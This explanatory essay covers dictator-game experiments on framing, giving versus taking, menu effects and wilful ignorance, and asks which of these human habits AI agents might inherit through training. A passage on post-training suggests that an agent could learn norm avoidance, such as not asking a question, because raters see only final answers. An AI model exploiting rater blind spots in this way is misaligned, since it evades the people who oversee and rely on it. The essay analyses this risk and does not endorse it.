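# Should artificial agents inherit human framing sensitivity and norm avoidance?

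## Two ways to model a choice, and what an agent could inherit

In a common type of economics experiment, one person, the decider, has $10 and chooses how many dollars to give a stranger who has nothing. In another version, each starts with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven whole-dollar divisions, from everything for the decider to everything for the stranger. But to finish with $8 and leave the stranger $2, the decider has to give $2 in the first version and take $3 in the second, and people treat these as different actions. Krupka and Weber (2013) built a study around this pair of versions in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*.

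An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as spending from a shared budget or settling a refund with a customer. Its designers could copy all, some or none of the ways people depart from choosing by payoffs alone. Some of these departures look like respect, as when people treat money in the stranger's hand as belonging to the stranger. Others look like a weakness, because whoever words the choice can steer it. Still others look like evasion, as when a person avoids finding out whom a decision hurts. Two models from economics help to sort out these departures. In one, a choice depends only on the final amounts, while in the other it also depends on the act itself.

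### The dictator game

The experiment is a version of the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to split money with a recipient who has no say. The two usually play only once and never learn each other's names.

The game is useful because its rules are simple. The recipient cannot refuse the split or retaliate, and there are no future dealings to protect, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. Krupka and Weber also chose the game because the recipient does nothing, so if sharing changes between two versions, the cause cannot be a new guess about how the recipient will respond. Even in an anonymous room, the dictator may still be influenced by thoughts of what an onlooker would say.

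### When only the amounts count

A distributional preference depends only on who ends up with how much. Plain selfishness is the simplest case. The best-known version with some concern for others comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who proposed that people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are the ones behind. For two people, with x for one's own payoff and y for the other person's, their function is

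U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much it bothers a person to have less than the other, and β how much it bothers the person to have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, and that it is at least 0 but less than 1. A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead does not care whether the next dollar stays or goes to the other person, because giving it away costs $1 but closes the gap by $2. At β = 1 the person would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to make the other lose $1.25.

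In a $10 dictator game, a dictator who keeps x dollars, where x is at least half, has utility U = x − β(2x − 10). If β is below 0.5, utility rises with every dollar kept, so the dictator keeps everything. If β is above 0.5, the dictator keeps only half. Fehr and Schmidt considered this all-or-half prediction too extreme, and suggested a version in which discomfort grows faster than the dictator's lead over the recipient.

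Now put the $8 and $2 division into the function, once for each version of the experiment:

- Give $2: the payoffs are (8, 2), so U = 8 − 6β.
- Take $3: the payoffs are (8, 2), so U = 8 − 6β.

The other ten divisions come out equal in the same way, so the division a dictator likes best is the same in both versions. Making the function nonlinear does not change this, because it still depends on the same two numbers. Replacing dislike of inequality with altruism or a concern for the total does not change it either. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) point out that no function of payoffs alone can take account of how an option is worded.

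The argument assumes that α, β and the division people regard as the fair starting point for comparison all stay fixed. But Fehr and Schmidt expected a person to mind inequality differently with a friend than in a business deal with a stranger, and they chose the equal split as the point of comparison because it seemed natural among strangers in a laboratory. If β rises whenever the dictator has to take, the function easily fits both versions. However, the fit then depends on the difference between giving and taking, so the preference is no longer purely distributional.

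### When the act counts too

Krupka and Weber put the act into the function openly:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ × N(a)

Here a is an act open to the decider, π(a) is the money it brings them, and V is the value they put on that money, which rises with the amount. N(a) is the act's appropriateness rating, from −1 to 1, based on how socially acceptable people jointly judge it to be. The weight γ ≥ 0 measures how much the decider cares about those ratings. A decider with γ = 0 chooses the act that brings them the most money. If γ is positive, they are also motivated by norm compliance, which means choosing an act because others regard it as appropriate, apart from its payoffs.

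This formula does not include the recipient's payoff. The recipient matters only through N, to the extent that people judge acts by their effects on recipients.

N attaches to acts because, on the account that Krupka and Weber adopt, norms apply to acts. A norm requires or forbids an act, so two acts with the same result can fall under different norms. The rating concerns what people think one should do, which may differ from what most people do and from the decider's own conscience. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan choosing dinner, who may expect most people to find a steak perfectly acceptable and still think it wrong to buy one. Some economists have therefore replaced N with a term for personal conviction, or added such a term alongside it.

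An example with invented numbers shows how the function can distinguish two situations with the same payoffs. Let V be the number of dollars and γ be 2, and suppose the dictator is considering only two divisions.

| Act | Final payoffs | N(a) | u(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2 | $8, $2 | −0.4 | 7.2 |
| Give $5 | $5, $5 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Take $3 | $8, $2 | −0.7 | 6.6 |
| Take nothing | $5, $5 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

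When the dictator starts with all the money, keeping $8 scores higher than splitting equally, 7.2 to 6.8. When each player starts with $5, the equal split scores higher, 6.8 to 6.6. Keeping $8 brings in $3 more than the equal split in both versions, but its rating is lower by 1.3 in the giving version and by 1.6 in the taking version. γ converts that drop into dollars. With these ratings, a dictator switches only if γ is between about 1.9 and 2.3. A dictator with a lower γ cares less about the ratings and keeps the $8 both times, while one with a higher γ splits equally both times.

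A formula like this could fit any behavior if the analyst were free to pick N after seeing the choices. Krupka and Weber therefore collected the ratings from one group of people and the choices from another.

### Separating the terms

All of this concerns outcome-invariant shifts, which are changes in what people choose even though every available final payoff, to everyone, stays the same. The dictator in the table makes one, leaving $2 in the giving version and $5 in the taking version.

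Framing sensitivity means choosing differently when the description or setting changes but the payoffs do not. Giving the stranger $5 before the choice begins is a change of setting. Framing sensitivity need not involve norms. For example, a doctor might prefer a treatment when shown its survival rate but reject it when shown the matching death rate.

Relabeling is narrower because it changes only the words for the options, the game or the roles, as when an experimenter calls the generous option "donate" for some dictators and "boost" for others. The giving and taking versions also differ in who holds the money at the start. Krupka and Weber handed out envelopes of real dollar bills, with ten in one envelope and none in the other, or five in each.

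Norm avoidance means arranging in advance not to know, not to be asked or not to act oneself, so that a burdensome norm seems not to apply. *Objective and subjective compliance* (Spiekermann and Weiss, 2016) describes an employer who accepts that good work deserves a bonus. The employee is leaving for good, and two clients could report on the work. The employee's friend replies only with praise, and the employee's foe replies only with complaints. Both are honest, but both often fail to answer. If the employer asks only the foe, she either hears something that lowers the bonus or hears nothing and gives what she would have given anyway. She has not lied, and by her own reading of the norm she has complied with it.

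Moral wiggle room is the feature of a situation that gives a person an excuse for a selfish choice. Here, it is the employer's freedom to pick her informants. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, built such room into dictator games by letting the dictator leave uncertain how a choice would affect the recipient. As Larson and Capra (2009) describe the design in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, the excuse was free and took only the click of a button. By contrast, Bicchieri and Chavez (2013), in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, use "norm evasion" to mean the deliberate, private violation of a norm, which does not require the norm to seem inapplicable.

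Norm avoidance can itself produce an outcome-invariant shift. Suppose a dictator can leave quietly with the $10, in which case the recipient gets nothing and never learns there was a game. The payoffs are the same as if the dictator stayed and kept everything. But leaving has its own rating, and if people judge it less harshly than staying and keeping everything, u is higher for leaving. So the formula that makes a person hesitate to take a stranger's $5 can also make the same person leave the game, and it doesn't identify either response as better.

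### How an agent could come to have these traits

Many current agents run on a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can then write answers, plans and instructions for other software. After this training, developers refine the model in a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, improvements in AI increasingly come from this stage.

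Much of post-training relies on reward, a number that the training software computes for something the agent did. The software then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The agent need not want the reward. An outcome-based reward depends only on results, such as payoffs, and not on how an act is described or classified. It is the closest thing in training to a distributional preference, although the designer still decides whose payoffs count.

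An agent can pick up human habits of judgment without anyone intending it. People write differently about taking than about not giving, and about someone who knew than about someone who never asked. A program that predicts such text well will tend to reproduce the verdicts and excuses in it. Developers also ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. If the raters disapprove of taking more than giving when the payoffs are equal, taking will receive a lower reward. The agent can also learn norm avoidance at this stage, because raters who see only the final answer cannot penalize it for failing to ask a question.

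An agent may learn different things from text and from ratings. Text that records what people did reflects the whole trade-off between money and norms, including γ, while ratings of what people approve of are closer to N alone.

A designer could also build the norm in by using V(π(a)) + γ × N(a) as the reward. The designer would choose the weight γ, and the hard part would be finding N for situations that nobody has rated. A language model might supply it. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the instructions of dictator games. They asked it to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how negative or positive 1,000 people in the country of the experiment would on average find keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. These scores measured sentiment, which is not quite the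 same as appropriateness, and the researchers used them in a utility function to predict the choices of human dictators, not to train an agent. Still, a similar score could be used in a reward.

Much of what the agent learns would depend on two details of such a reward. The first is whether N depends on the words of the description or on a record of who held the money. Relabeling changes the reward if N depends on the words, but if N depends on the record, the money has to move. The second detail is whether N applies to the facts or to the agent's beliefs about them, a distinction Spiekermann and Weiss draw for people. Someone who thinks the norm depends on the facts has every reason to find them out, while someone who thinks it depends on belief can gain by choosing what to learn.

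The remaining route is training on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how the AI company trains its language model, Claude, with a document that sets out the values Claude should have. Claude uses the document to write training material, including conversations where the document might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. These rankings can replace human ratings. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with some hard limits, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

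What an agent inherits from a principle depends on what the principle mentions. Three invented examples show the difference. Who holds the money at the start is irrelevant under "Leave everyone with the same amount", but it matters under "Do not take what another person holds without asking". "Do nothing that you know will hurt someone" leaves open whether the agent has to find out if an action will hurt someone. Even when the principles are carefully written, the model that applies them learned what "take" and "hurt" mean from human writing, so its interpretation can reintroduce a habit that the drafters left out.

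## Framing sensitivity in human choice

The worked example above used invented ratings. Krupka and Weber collected real ones from 199 people recruited through three American universities, then compared them with what 106 other students did with real money. The dictator starts with all $10 in what they call the standard game, and each player starts with $5 in what they call the bully game.

### Measuring appropriateness

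People asked directly whether it is all right to keep the money can give whatever answer makes them look good. Krupka and Weber therefore used a coordination game, in which players win by giving the same answer as others without talking to them. Each rater read a description of one of the two versions, with all eleven acts and their payoffs. For each act, the rater chose one of four answers, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which the researchers scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The experimenter then drew one act at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose answer matched the most common one in the session.

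A rater who wants the bonus has to predict what the others will say. If people share a norm, it is the obvious thing to match on. The rules don't require this, since raters would also all earn the bonus if they gave all eleven acts the same rating. But the raters' answers changed from act to act, and mostly in the same way. Krupka and Weber think the raters were not just reporting what people usually do, because nearly all of them would then have had to believe that nearly everyone splits equally, which is far from true.

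The mean ratings for the acts that leave the dictator with at least half were:

| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
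| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Take nothing | 0.93 |

For the $8 and $2 split, the most common answer was "somewhat inappropriate" in the standard game and "very inappropriate" in the bully game. For the $6 and $4 split, raters on average judged giving $4 mildly acceptable and taking $1 mildly unacceptable. The gap between the games is smaller for keeping everything, probably because raters already put that act near the bottom of the scale. Raters disagreed most about extreme generosity. In the standard game, 43% called giving away all $10 very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate.

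The ratings lead to two predictions. Taking any amount is rated less appropriate than failing to give the same amount, so more dictators should split equally in the bully game. But for a dictator who has already decided to take something, taking everything lowers the rating only a little further. Going from $8 to $10 lowers it by 0.23 in the bully game, compared with 0.36 in the standard game. So among dictators who do not split equally, a larger share should keep everything in the bully game.

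### What the dictators did

The 106 dictators were students who stayed behind after large lectures at Carnegie Mellon University. Each walked alone into a hallway, moved dollar bills between two envelopes and dropped the recipient's envelope into a sealed box, so nobody could tell how much each person had left. Fifty-two played the standard game and 54 played the bully game.

On average, dictators left the recipient $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Excluding the nine people who gave away more than half, 8 of 48 dictators (17%) split equally in the standard game, against 18 of 49 (37%) in the bully game. The share who left between $1 and $4 fell from 46% to 28%.

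In each game, 16 dictators left the recipient nothing. The second prediction therefore holds only as a proportion, because those who left nothing made up 40% of the dictators who left less than half in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Giving the recipient $5 at the start did not make complete selfishness noticeably rarer, but it reduced the number of dictators who kept most of the money and left a little.

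### One utility function with two rankings

Krupka and Weber then estimated how much weight the dictators put on money and on the ratings. Treating the value of money as proportional to its amount, they obtained

u = 0.656 × (dollars kept) + 1.858 × (appropriateness rating)

With these weights, the two most popular acts score as follows:

- Standard game, keep everything: 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.80 = 5.07
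- Standard game, split equally: 3.28 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90
- Bully game, take everything: 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.90 = 4.89
- Bully game, leave the equal split alone: 3.28 + 1.858 × 0.93 = 5.01

As with the invented ratings, the ranking reverses even though the payoffs and both weights stay the same. Keeping everything ranks first in the standard game and second in the bully game.

Raising an action's rating from −1 to 1 adds 2 × 1.858 = 3.716 to its score, as much as an extra $5.66 adds. So the average dictator would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

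The reversal is marginal, though. It requires a price between about $5.46 and $5.99, and the standard error of the estimate is 49 cents. The choices are stronger evidence that behavior shifted.

Real people also do not all pick the top-scoring act. The statistical model behind the weights, a conditional logit, makes the probability of an act proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so acts with nearly equal scores are chosen nearly equally often. Applied to all eleven acts, the model predicts that about 19% of people split equally in the standard game and 27% in the bully game, while 23% or 24% keep everything in either game. Among all the dictators, 15% actually split equally in the standard game and 33% in the bully game, while 31% and 30% kept everything. The model correctly predicts that equal splits become more common while the share who keep everything barely changes, but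 its predicted rise in equal splits is less than half the actual rise.

The weights carry over to some experiments better than to others. In data from Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, whose dictators could leave the game quietly, the price of compliance was $5.68, almost the same as the original estimate. In a game with $5 at stake it was only $2.67, so weights taken from the $10 games predict too much fairness there. Krupka and Weber expect that much larger stakes would also require different weights.

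### Changing who starts with the money

The bully game changes both the wording and who holds the money at the start. Other researchers have tested whether the result holds up and which change matters.

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) repeated the standard-game ratings with 114 students in Maastricht and found similar results. Outside observers rated the $8 and $2 split at −0.44, the same as in the original study. Dictators and recipients who had just played the game had something to excuse or resent, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the observers'.

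Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of both versions in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*. In January 2024 they surveyed 751 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Some played the original coordination game, some gave their own verdicts, and others guessed those verdicts. The researchers paid for correct guesses in only some conditions. Under all five methods, people rated taking as less appropriate than failing to give when the dictator ended up with more than the other player. In the direct repeat of the original method, only 3 of the 22 average ratings differed significantly from those of 2013.

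About half the people who played the coordination game failed a question about their task and could continue only after finding the right answer. Huffman and colleagues found the smallest gap between ratings of giving and taking in this group, about 0.22 points on average, compared with about 0.43 among people who simply gave their own judgments. This raises a concern about the method. If confusion or guesswork blurs the ratings, the original study probably understated how differently people judge the two acts.

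However, Huffman and colleagues did not rerun the dictator game, and the evidence on choices is much weaker. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) cite one earlier experiment, by Swope and colleagues, in which dictators were more generous when the money started with the recipient, and five papers that did not find this difference.

Saha and co-authors offer one explanation for the null results. In their experiment, which had equal numbers of men and women, women left more for the recipient when they could take and men left less, so the average did not differ between giving and taking. This explanation cannot be complete, because Krupka and Weber's dictators were mostly men. If men generally behaved as they did in Saha and co-authors' experiment, the bully game should have lowered sharing in Krupka and Weber's sample, but sharing went up.

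A simpler explanation is that the expected effect on the average is tiny. Krupka and Weber's ratings don't clearly predict whether average giving should rise or fall, because more equal splits raise it while fewer small gifts lower it. With their estimated weights, the logit model predicts a rise from $2.70 to $2.88. An 80% chance of detecting that 18-cent difference would require more than 2,000 dictators in each version, and the same chance of detecting the predicted rise in equal splits would require about 500 in each. A study of ordinary size that finds no difference in average giving is therefore very weak evidence against the idea that people respond to norms. The small predicted effect also suggests that the 65-cent difference among Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators may be partly due to chance.

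Another difficulty is that people who hold money in an experiment may not see it as theirs. *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, a classroom study, compared three sets of standard dictator-game instructions and found that small differences between them changed whom people saw as entitled to the money. Students who understood the task as dividing a sum gave the recipient 52% on average, while those who understood it as a test of generosity gave 35%. Two laboratories can therefore both start the recipient with $5 and still leave participants with different views of who owns it.

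Possession has a clearer effect when people have worked for the money. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. When the experimenter had handed out these sums, the median dictator took $4.50. In another treatment, both players first earned the same sums by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Only 13 of those 47 dictators took anything, and two-thirds neither gave nor took. The available payoffs were identical, so this is a large outcome-invariant shift. The share of dictators who gave something was 10% without the work and 6% with it, so the shift was not a rise in generosity.

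### Changing only the words

The best-known example of relabeling uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play several rounds. The researchers called it the Community Game for half of the players and the Wall Street Game for the other half. Players cooperated more in the Community Game, in the first round and overall, and the name affected cooperation far more than people who knew the players had predicted. Those people also used the players' reputations to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

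It is tempting to conclude that the word "community" makes people care more about others. But a player in this game also has to guess what the other player will do, and the name may change the guess. Suppose mutual cooperation pays $3 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Take a player with the Fehr and Schmidt utility function from earlier, with α and β both at 0.5:

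- If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.
- If the other defects, cooperating is worth 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2 and defecting is worth 1.

This player wants to do whatever the other does, and should cooperate only if the chance of the other cooperating is above 75%. If the name "Community Game" raises the player's estimate of that chance from 70% to 80%, the player switches from defecting to cooperating, even though their preferences are purely distributional and have not changed.

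Ellingsen and co-authors (2012) tested this explanation. In their prisoner's dilemma, people again cooperated more under the name Community Game than under the name Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own action. Capraro and Vanzo note that it also vanished when the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. If the name had given people a new taste for cooperation, it should have raised cooperation in these versions too.

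Even the direction of the effect can change. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players took turns contributing to a joint fund over several rounds, and they contributed more when the experimenters called the game the Wall Street game. The name made no difference once the researchers accounted for what players expected of one another. A name can therefore shift behavior even when players move in turn, at least over repeated rounds, but again it seems to work through expectations. The same name may lead different groups to expect different levels of cooperation.

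If a game's name affects choices by changing what players expect others to do, it should have no effect in a dictator game, where the dictator doesn't need to guess anyone's behavior. Dreber and co-authors (2013) ran three large experiments in which they changed the name of the dictator game, and in one of them they also changed the labels on the actions. They found no effect on giving.

Morally charged words can change people's choices. Capraro and Vanzo reduced the dictator game to two options so they could vary a single word in the instructions. Either the dictator got 50 cents and the other person got nothing, or the reverse. Some of the 567 participants, recruited online, chose between "steal" and "don't steal". Others saw the same choice with "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" in place of "steal". When the word was "steal", 29.5% let the other person have the money, significantly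 more than with any other word, compared with 5.0% for "boost".

Between these extremes the differences were mostly small. The difference between "give" and "take" was not significant, consistent with the null results for taking. A separate group of 221 people rated how right or wrong each option was, such as stealing, not stealing or donating. The more the moral ratings of the two options differed under a given word, the more often dictators had chosen the generous one.

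The experiment cannot separate the emotional force of "steal" from what the word implies about ownership. Stealing means taking something from its owner without consent, so a dictator who reads "steal", the strongest word in the experiment, has reason to suppose that the 50 cents already belong to the other person. "Boost" does not imply this. The implication was false or at best arbitrary, since the money came from the experimenters, but the dictators may still have responded to it. A fair choice also cost only 50 cents, so they had little financial reason to resist the influence of the wording.

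Similar evidence comes from other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. The responder knows the offer and so doesn't need to guess at the proposer's behavior. Yet according to a 2022 review by Capraro and colleagues, responders turned down offers more often when experimenters described refusal as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they described it as "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, deciders chose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. They leaned toward equality when the labels were "more fair" and "less fair", and toward the larger total when the labels were "more generous" and "less generous". Each division has an advantage, equality or a larger total, and the labels brought one or the other to mind.

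Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists should study language-based preferences, which depend on the options' descriptions as well as their payoffs. This idea is broader than Krupka and Weber's function, in which wording matters only if it changes the appropriateness rating, because a language-based preference can respond to any feature of a description. Appropriateness may be enough to explain framing effects in dictator games. In *Rhetoric matters*, Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) vary the wording of a series of dictator games and argue that the wording evokes norms, which then influence the choice. According to Capraro and Vanzo, dictators in that study were more generous when the instructions presented the choice as a tax.

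A wider test comes from the 2024 study in which Capraro and colleagues had GPT-4 score the instructions of dictator games. They gathered 61 sets of instructions from 12 papers. From the scores they computed how much more positive the generous options sounded than keeping everything:

- If giving everything scored no higher than giving half, the measure was the score for giving half minus the score for keeping everything.
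- If giving everything scored higher, the measure was the average score of the two generous options minus the score for keeping everything.

They found that this measure helped explain how many dictators shared, beyond what the payoffs could. They estimated the relationship within each paper before combining the results, so differences between countries or groups of participants are unlikely to have produced it. But the instructions in a single paper can differ in more than tone, for instance in whom they present as the owner of the money.

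### Changing the menu

An experimenter can also keep the old options unchanged and add a new one. This is not strictly an outcome-invariant shift, because the new option adds a payoff that was not available before. It is still a good test of distributional preferences, because someone with such preferences may switch to the new option but has no reason to switch from one old option to another.

In List's baseline treatment, the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5, and the dictator could give up to $5 in steps of 50 cents. Seventeen of 24 dictators (71%) gave something. The next treatment also let dictators take $1 from the recipient, and only 16 of 46 (35%) gave anything. Five of 50 (10%) gave something when they could take up to $5.

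Givers becoming takers explains only part of the drop in giving. According to the 2022 review by Capraro and colleagues, only about 20% of dictators in the $1 treatment took the dollar. Even if all of them would have given in the baseline, the share of givers should have fallen only to about 51%. The rest of the drop comes from people who would have given something in the baseline but now neither gave nor took, although they could have done the same in the baseline.

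List's interpretation is that people infer from the menu of options which norm applies. In the baseline, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do, and an experimenter who hands over money and asks how much to pass on seems to expect a gift. When dictators can also take money, they can give nothing and still be visibly less selfish than the rules allow.

Krupka and Weber's raters took a similar view. They rated keeping everything at −0.75 without the option to take $1 and at −0.26 with it, while the ratings for giving half or more hardly changed. At the weights estimated from List's dictators, this difference is worth about 65 cents, a considerable amount in a $5 game. It also means that N(a) depends on the other acts available, so whoever sets the options can change an act's rating without changing the act itself.

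Bardsley had found the same thing before List did, in a study published in 2008. In the treatment closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and the option to take made them less willing to give. Capraro and Vanzo cite two papers, by Cappelen and colleagues and by Zhang and Ortmann, in which adding an option to take also reduced giving.

### Which changes move people reliably

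The menu effect is the best supported, because four research groups found it and giving dropped sharply in List's data. For the other changes, the results depend on whether one measures what people approve of or what they do.

| Change | Effect on ratings | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an option to take | Keeping everything looks less bad | Giving falls, in four separate studies |
| Money earned before the choice | Not measured in List's study | Much less taking, in one study |
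| Recipient holds money at the start | Taking rates below not giving, in 2013 and again in 2024 | More equal splits in one study; many null results |
| Morally loaded word for the act | Moral judgments change with the word | Clear for "steal", weak for milder words |
| Name of the game | Not measured in these studies | Changes cooperation, in either direction; no effect on dictators |

Of these framings, a neutral name is the least reliable way to change how much people care about each other, because its effects depend on having a second player whose behavior the first must predict. Loaded words are more reliable, but only the most loaded one, "steal", has an effect clearly different from the others, and it also implies ownership. Changing who starts with the money falls in between. People agree that taking the money is worse than keeping it, and this agreement held a decade later, in a representative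 sample, under five ways of asking and, for the standard game, in a different country. It affects behavior only weakly, because many dictators are either selfish enough to keep the money in both games or fair enough to split it in both.

An artificial agent trained on records of what people did would therefore learn a weak and unstable difference between giving and taking, while one trained on ratings would learn a much stronger one. The difference would probably be strongest with raters who state their own view, as developers usually ask them to, because Huffman and colleagues found the widest gap between giving and taking among those raters. An agent trained on such ratings could distinguish giving from taking more sharply than the people it learned from do when their own money is at stake.

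## Norm avoidance in human choice

Unlike the framing experiments, where the experimenter changed the situation, experiments on norm avoidance let dictators change it themselves, by staying ignorant of what an act does to the recipient or by leaving the game. People can also avoid a norm by handing the decision to another person or a machine.

### Declining a free look

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) reduced the dictator game to two options. Option A always pays the dictator $6 and option B always pays $5, but the recipient's payment depends on which of two payoff tables applies.

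| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

If interests conflict, choosing B costs the dictator $1 and brings the recipient $4 more. If they agree, A is better for both.

One group of dictators knew that interests conflicted, and 74% of them chose B. Another group knew only that the two tables were equally likely, but could click a button for free before choosing to find out which one applied. Spiekermann (2013) recounts in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that interests conflicted, only 25% chose A.

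In the conflict case as a whole, 37% of the dictators who could stay ignorant chose B, half the share among those who could not. Both groups could choose between the same final payoffs, so this is an outcome-invariant shift. Distributional preferences cannot explain it, because anyone willing to give up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more has a reason to check the payoffs when checking is free.

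Why so many people did not click is more puzzling than what they chose afterward. With equal odds, the recipient gets $3 on average from either option, while A pays the dictator $1 more, so even a fairly generous person who has not looked has little reason to choose B.

Dictators may also avoid clicking because it takes a little effort, delays the payment and requires an action, while staying ignorant requires none. Larson and Capra removed these differences by making each dictator open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. The experiment was also double-blind, so the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% stayed ignorant, and 22% chose fairly in the conflict case, compared with 78% of informed dictators. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so these percentages are rough, but they closely match the original result.

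*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variants of this experiment. It found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it, compared with a drop of 37 points in the original experiment.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews why the rate of willful ignorance varies. The rate ranges from 16% to 73% across 14 published articles, with a median of 44%. People look more often when looking or being fair costs them less, and less often under time pressure.

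The design of the screen also affects how often people choose ignorance. In an experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when dictators had to choose actively, and least common when the default was to reveal the payoffs. In a later experiment, Grossman and co-authors put the choices about information and money on separate screens, and ignorance fell substantially. But an earlier comparison of one screen with two had found almost no difference. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants and with donations, found no sign of willful ignorance at all. A rate such as 44% therefore depends partly on the screen and cannot be read as the share of people inclined to avoid the information.

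### Leaving quietly

A dictator can also avoid being asked to share. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006), dictators in a $10 game could take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient got nothing and never learned of the game. About a third did. Payoffs alone can't explain this, because a dictator who stayed could keep all $10, or keep $9 and give the recipient $1. Hardly anyone paid to leave when the recipient would not learn of the game either way. If those who left had mainly been escaping their own sense of fairness, they should have paid then too, so they more likely wanted to avoid disappointing someone who knew about the choice.

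In the version by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), dictators could leave the game without paying and keep the full $10. Krupka and Weber report that the average amount shared fell by about half, largely because most dictators left.

Krupka and Weber also had people rate how appropriate these acts were. The average rating was −0.07 for leaving with $10, −0.80 for keeping $10 in a game without an exit, and −0.82 for staying and keeping $10 when the dictator could have left. Although the average for leaving was close to neutral, the most common answer was "somewhat inappropriate", and raters agreed less about leaving than about the other acts.

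The weights that Krupka and Weber estimated from their standard and bully games can be applied here, as a check on whether those ratings could account for the exits:

- Leave with $10: 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.07 = 6.43
- Stay and keep $10: 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.82 = 5.04
- Stay and split equally: about 4.90

Leaving is worth about $2.12 more to the average dictator than staying and keeping everything, so paying $1 to leave would also be worthwhile if people rate it about the same as leaving for free.

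The utility function doesn't explain the ratings it uses, though, and there are at least two ways to understand them. Raters may think that a recipient who never hears of the game has no expectation for the dictator to disappoint. Or they may not think about the recipient when the dictator walks away, even though the recipient ends up just as poor.

### Facts about the act and facts about the norm

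What a norm requires in a given case depends on facts about the act, such as its consequences, and facts about the norm, such as whether other people accept it. Spiekermann classifies moral wiggle room by which kind of fact a person distorts, and whether they distort it in their own mind or in someone else's.

| | In one's own mind | In other people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the act | Not looking up the recipient's payoff | Passing off a large sum as a small one |
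| Facts about the norm | Coming to believe that a lenient norm applies | Persuading others that a lenient norm applies |

Ockenfels and Werner (2012) studied whether dictators would pass off a large sum as a small one, using a dictator game with 701 people on a German newspaper's website. The dictator had either €1,000 or €3,000, and the recipient knew that both were possible. A gift of €500 would look like an equal split if the recipient thought the dictator had €1,000. Of the dictators with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the recipient would not learn the true sum, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would. Few people did this, but it is hard to see why anyone would give exactly a sixth except to appear to have split €1,000 equally. Quiet exit also affects what the recipient believes, since the recipient never learns that there was anything to share.

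Spiekermann cites an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez as an example of a biased view of the norm. Participants played a $10 ultimatum game, in which the responder can refuse the proposer's offer. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or toss a coin to choose between the two. The coin toss is worth $6.50 to the proposer on average, compared with $5 for the equal split. Most players in both roles thought the equal split was fair and the $8 and $2 split was unfair, but 81% of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of responders.

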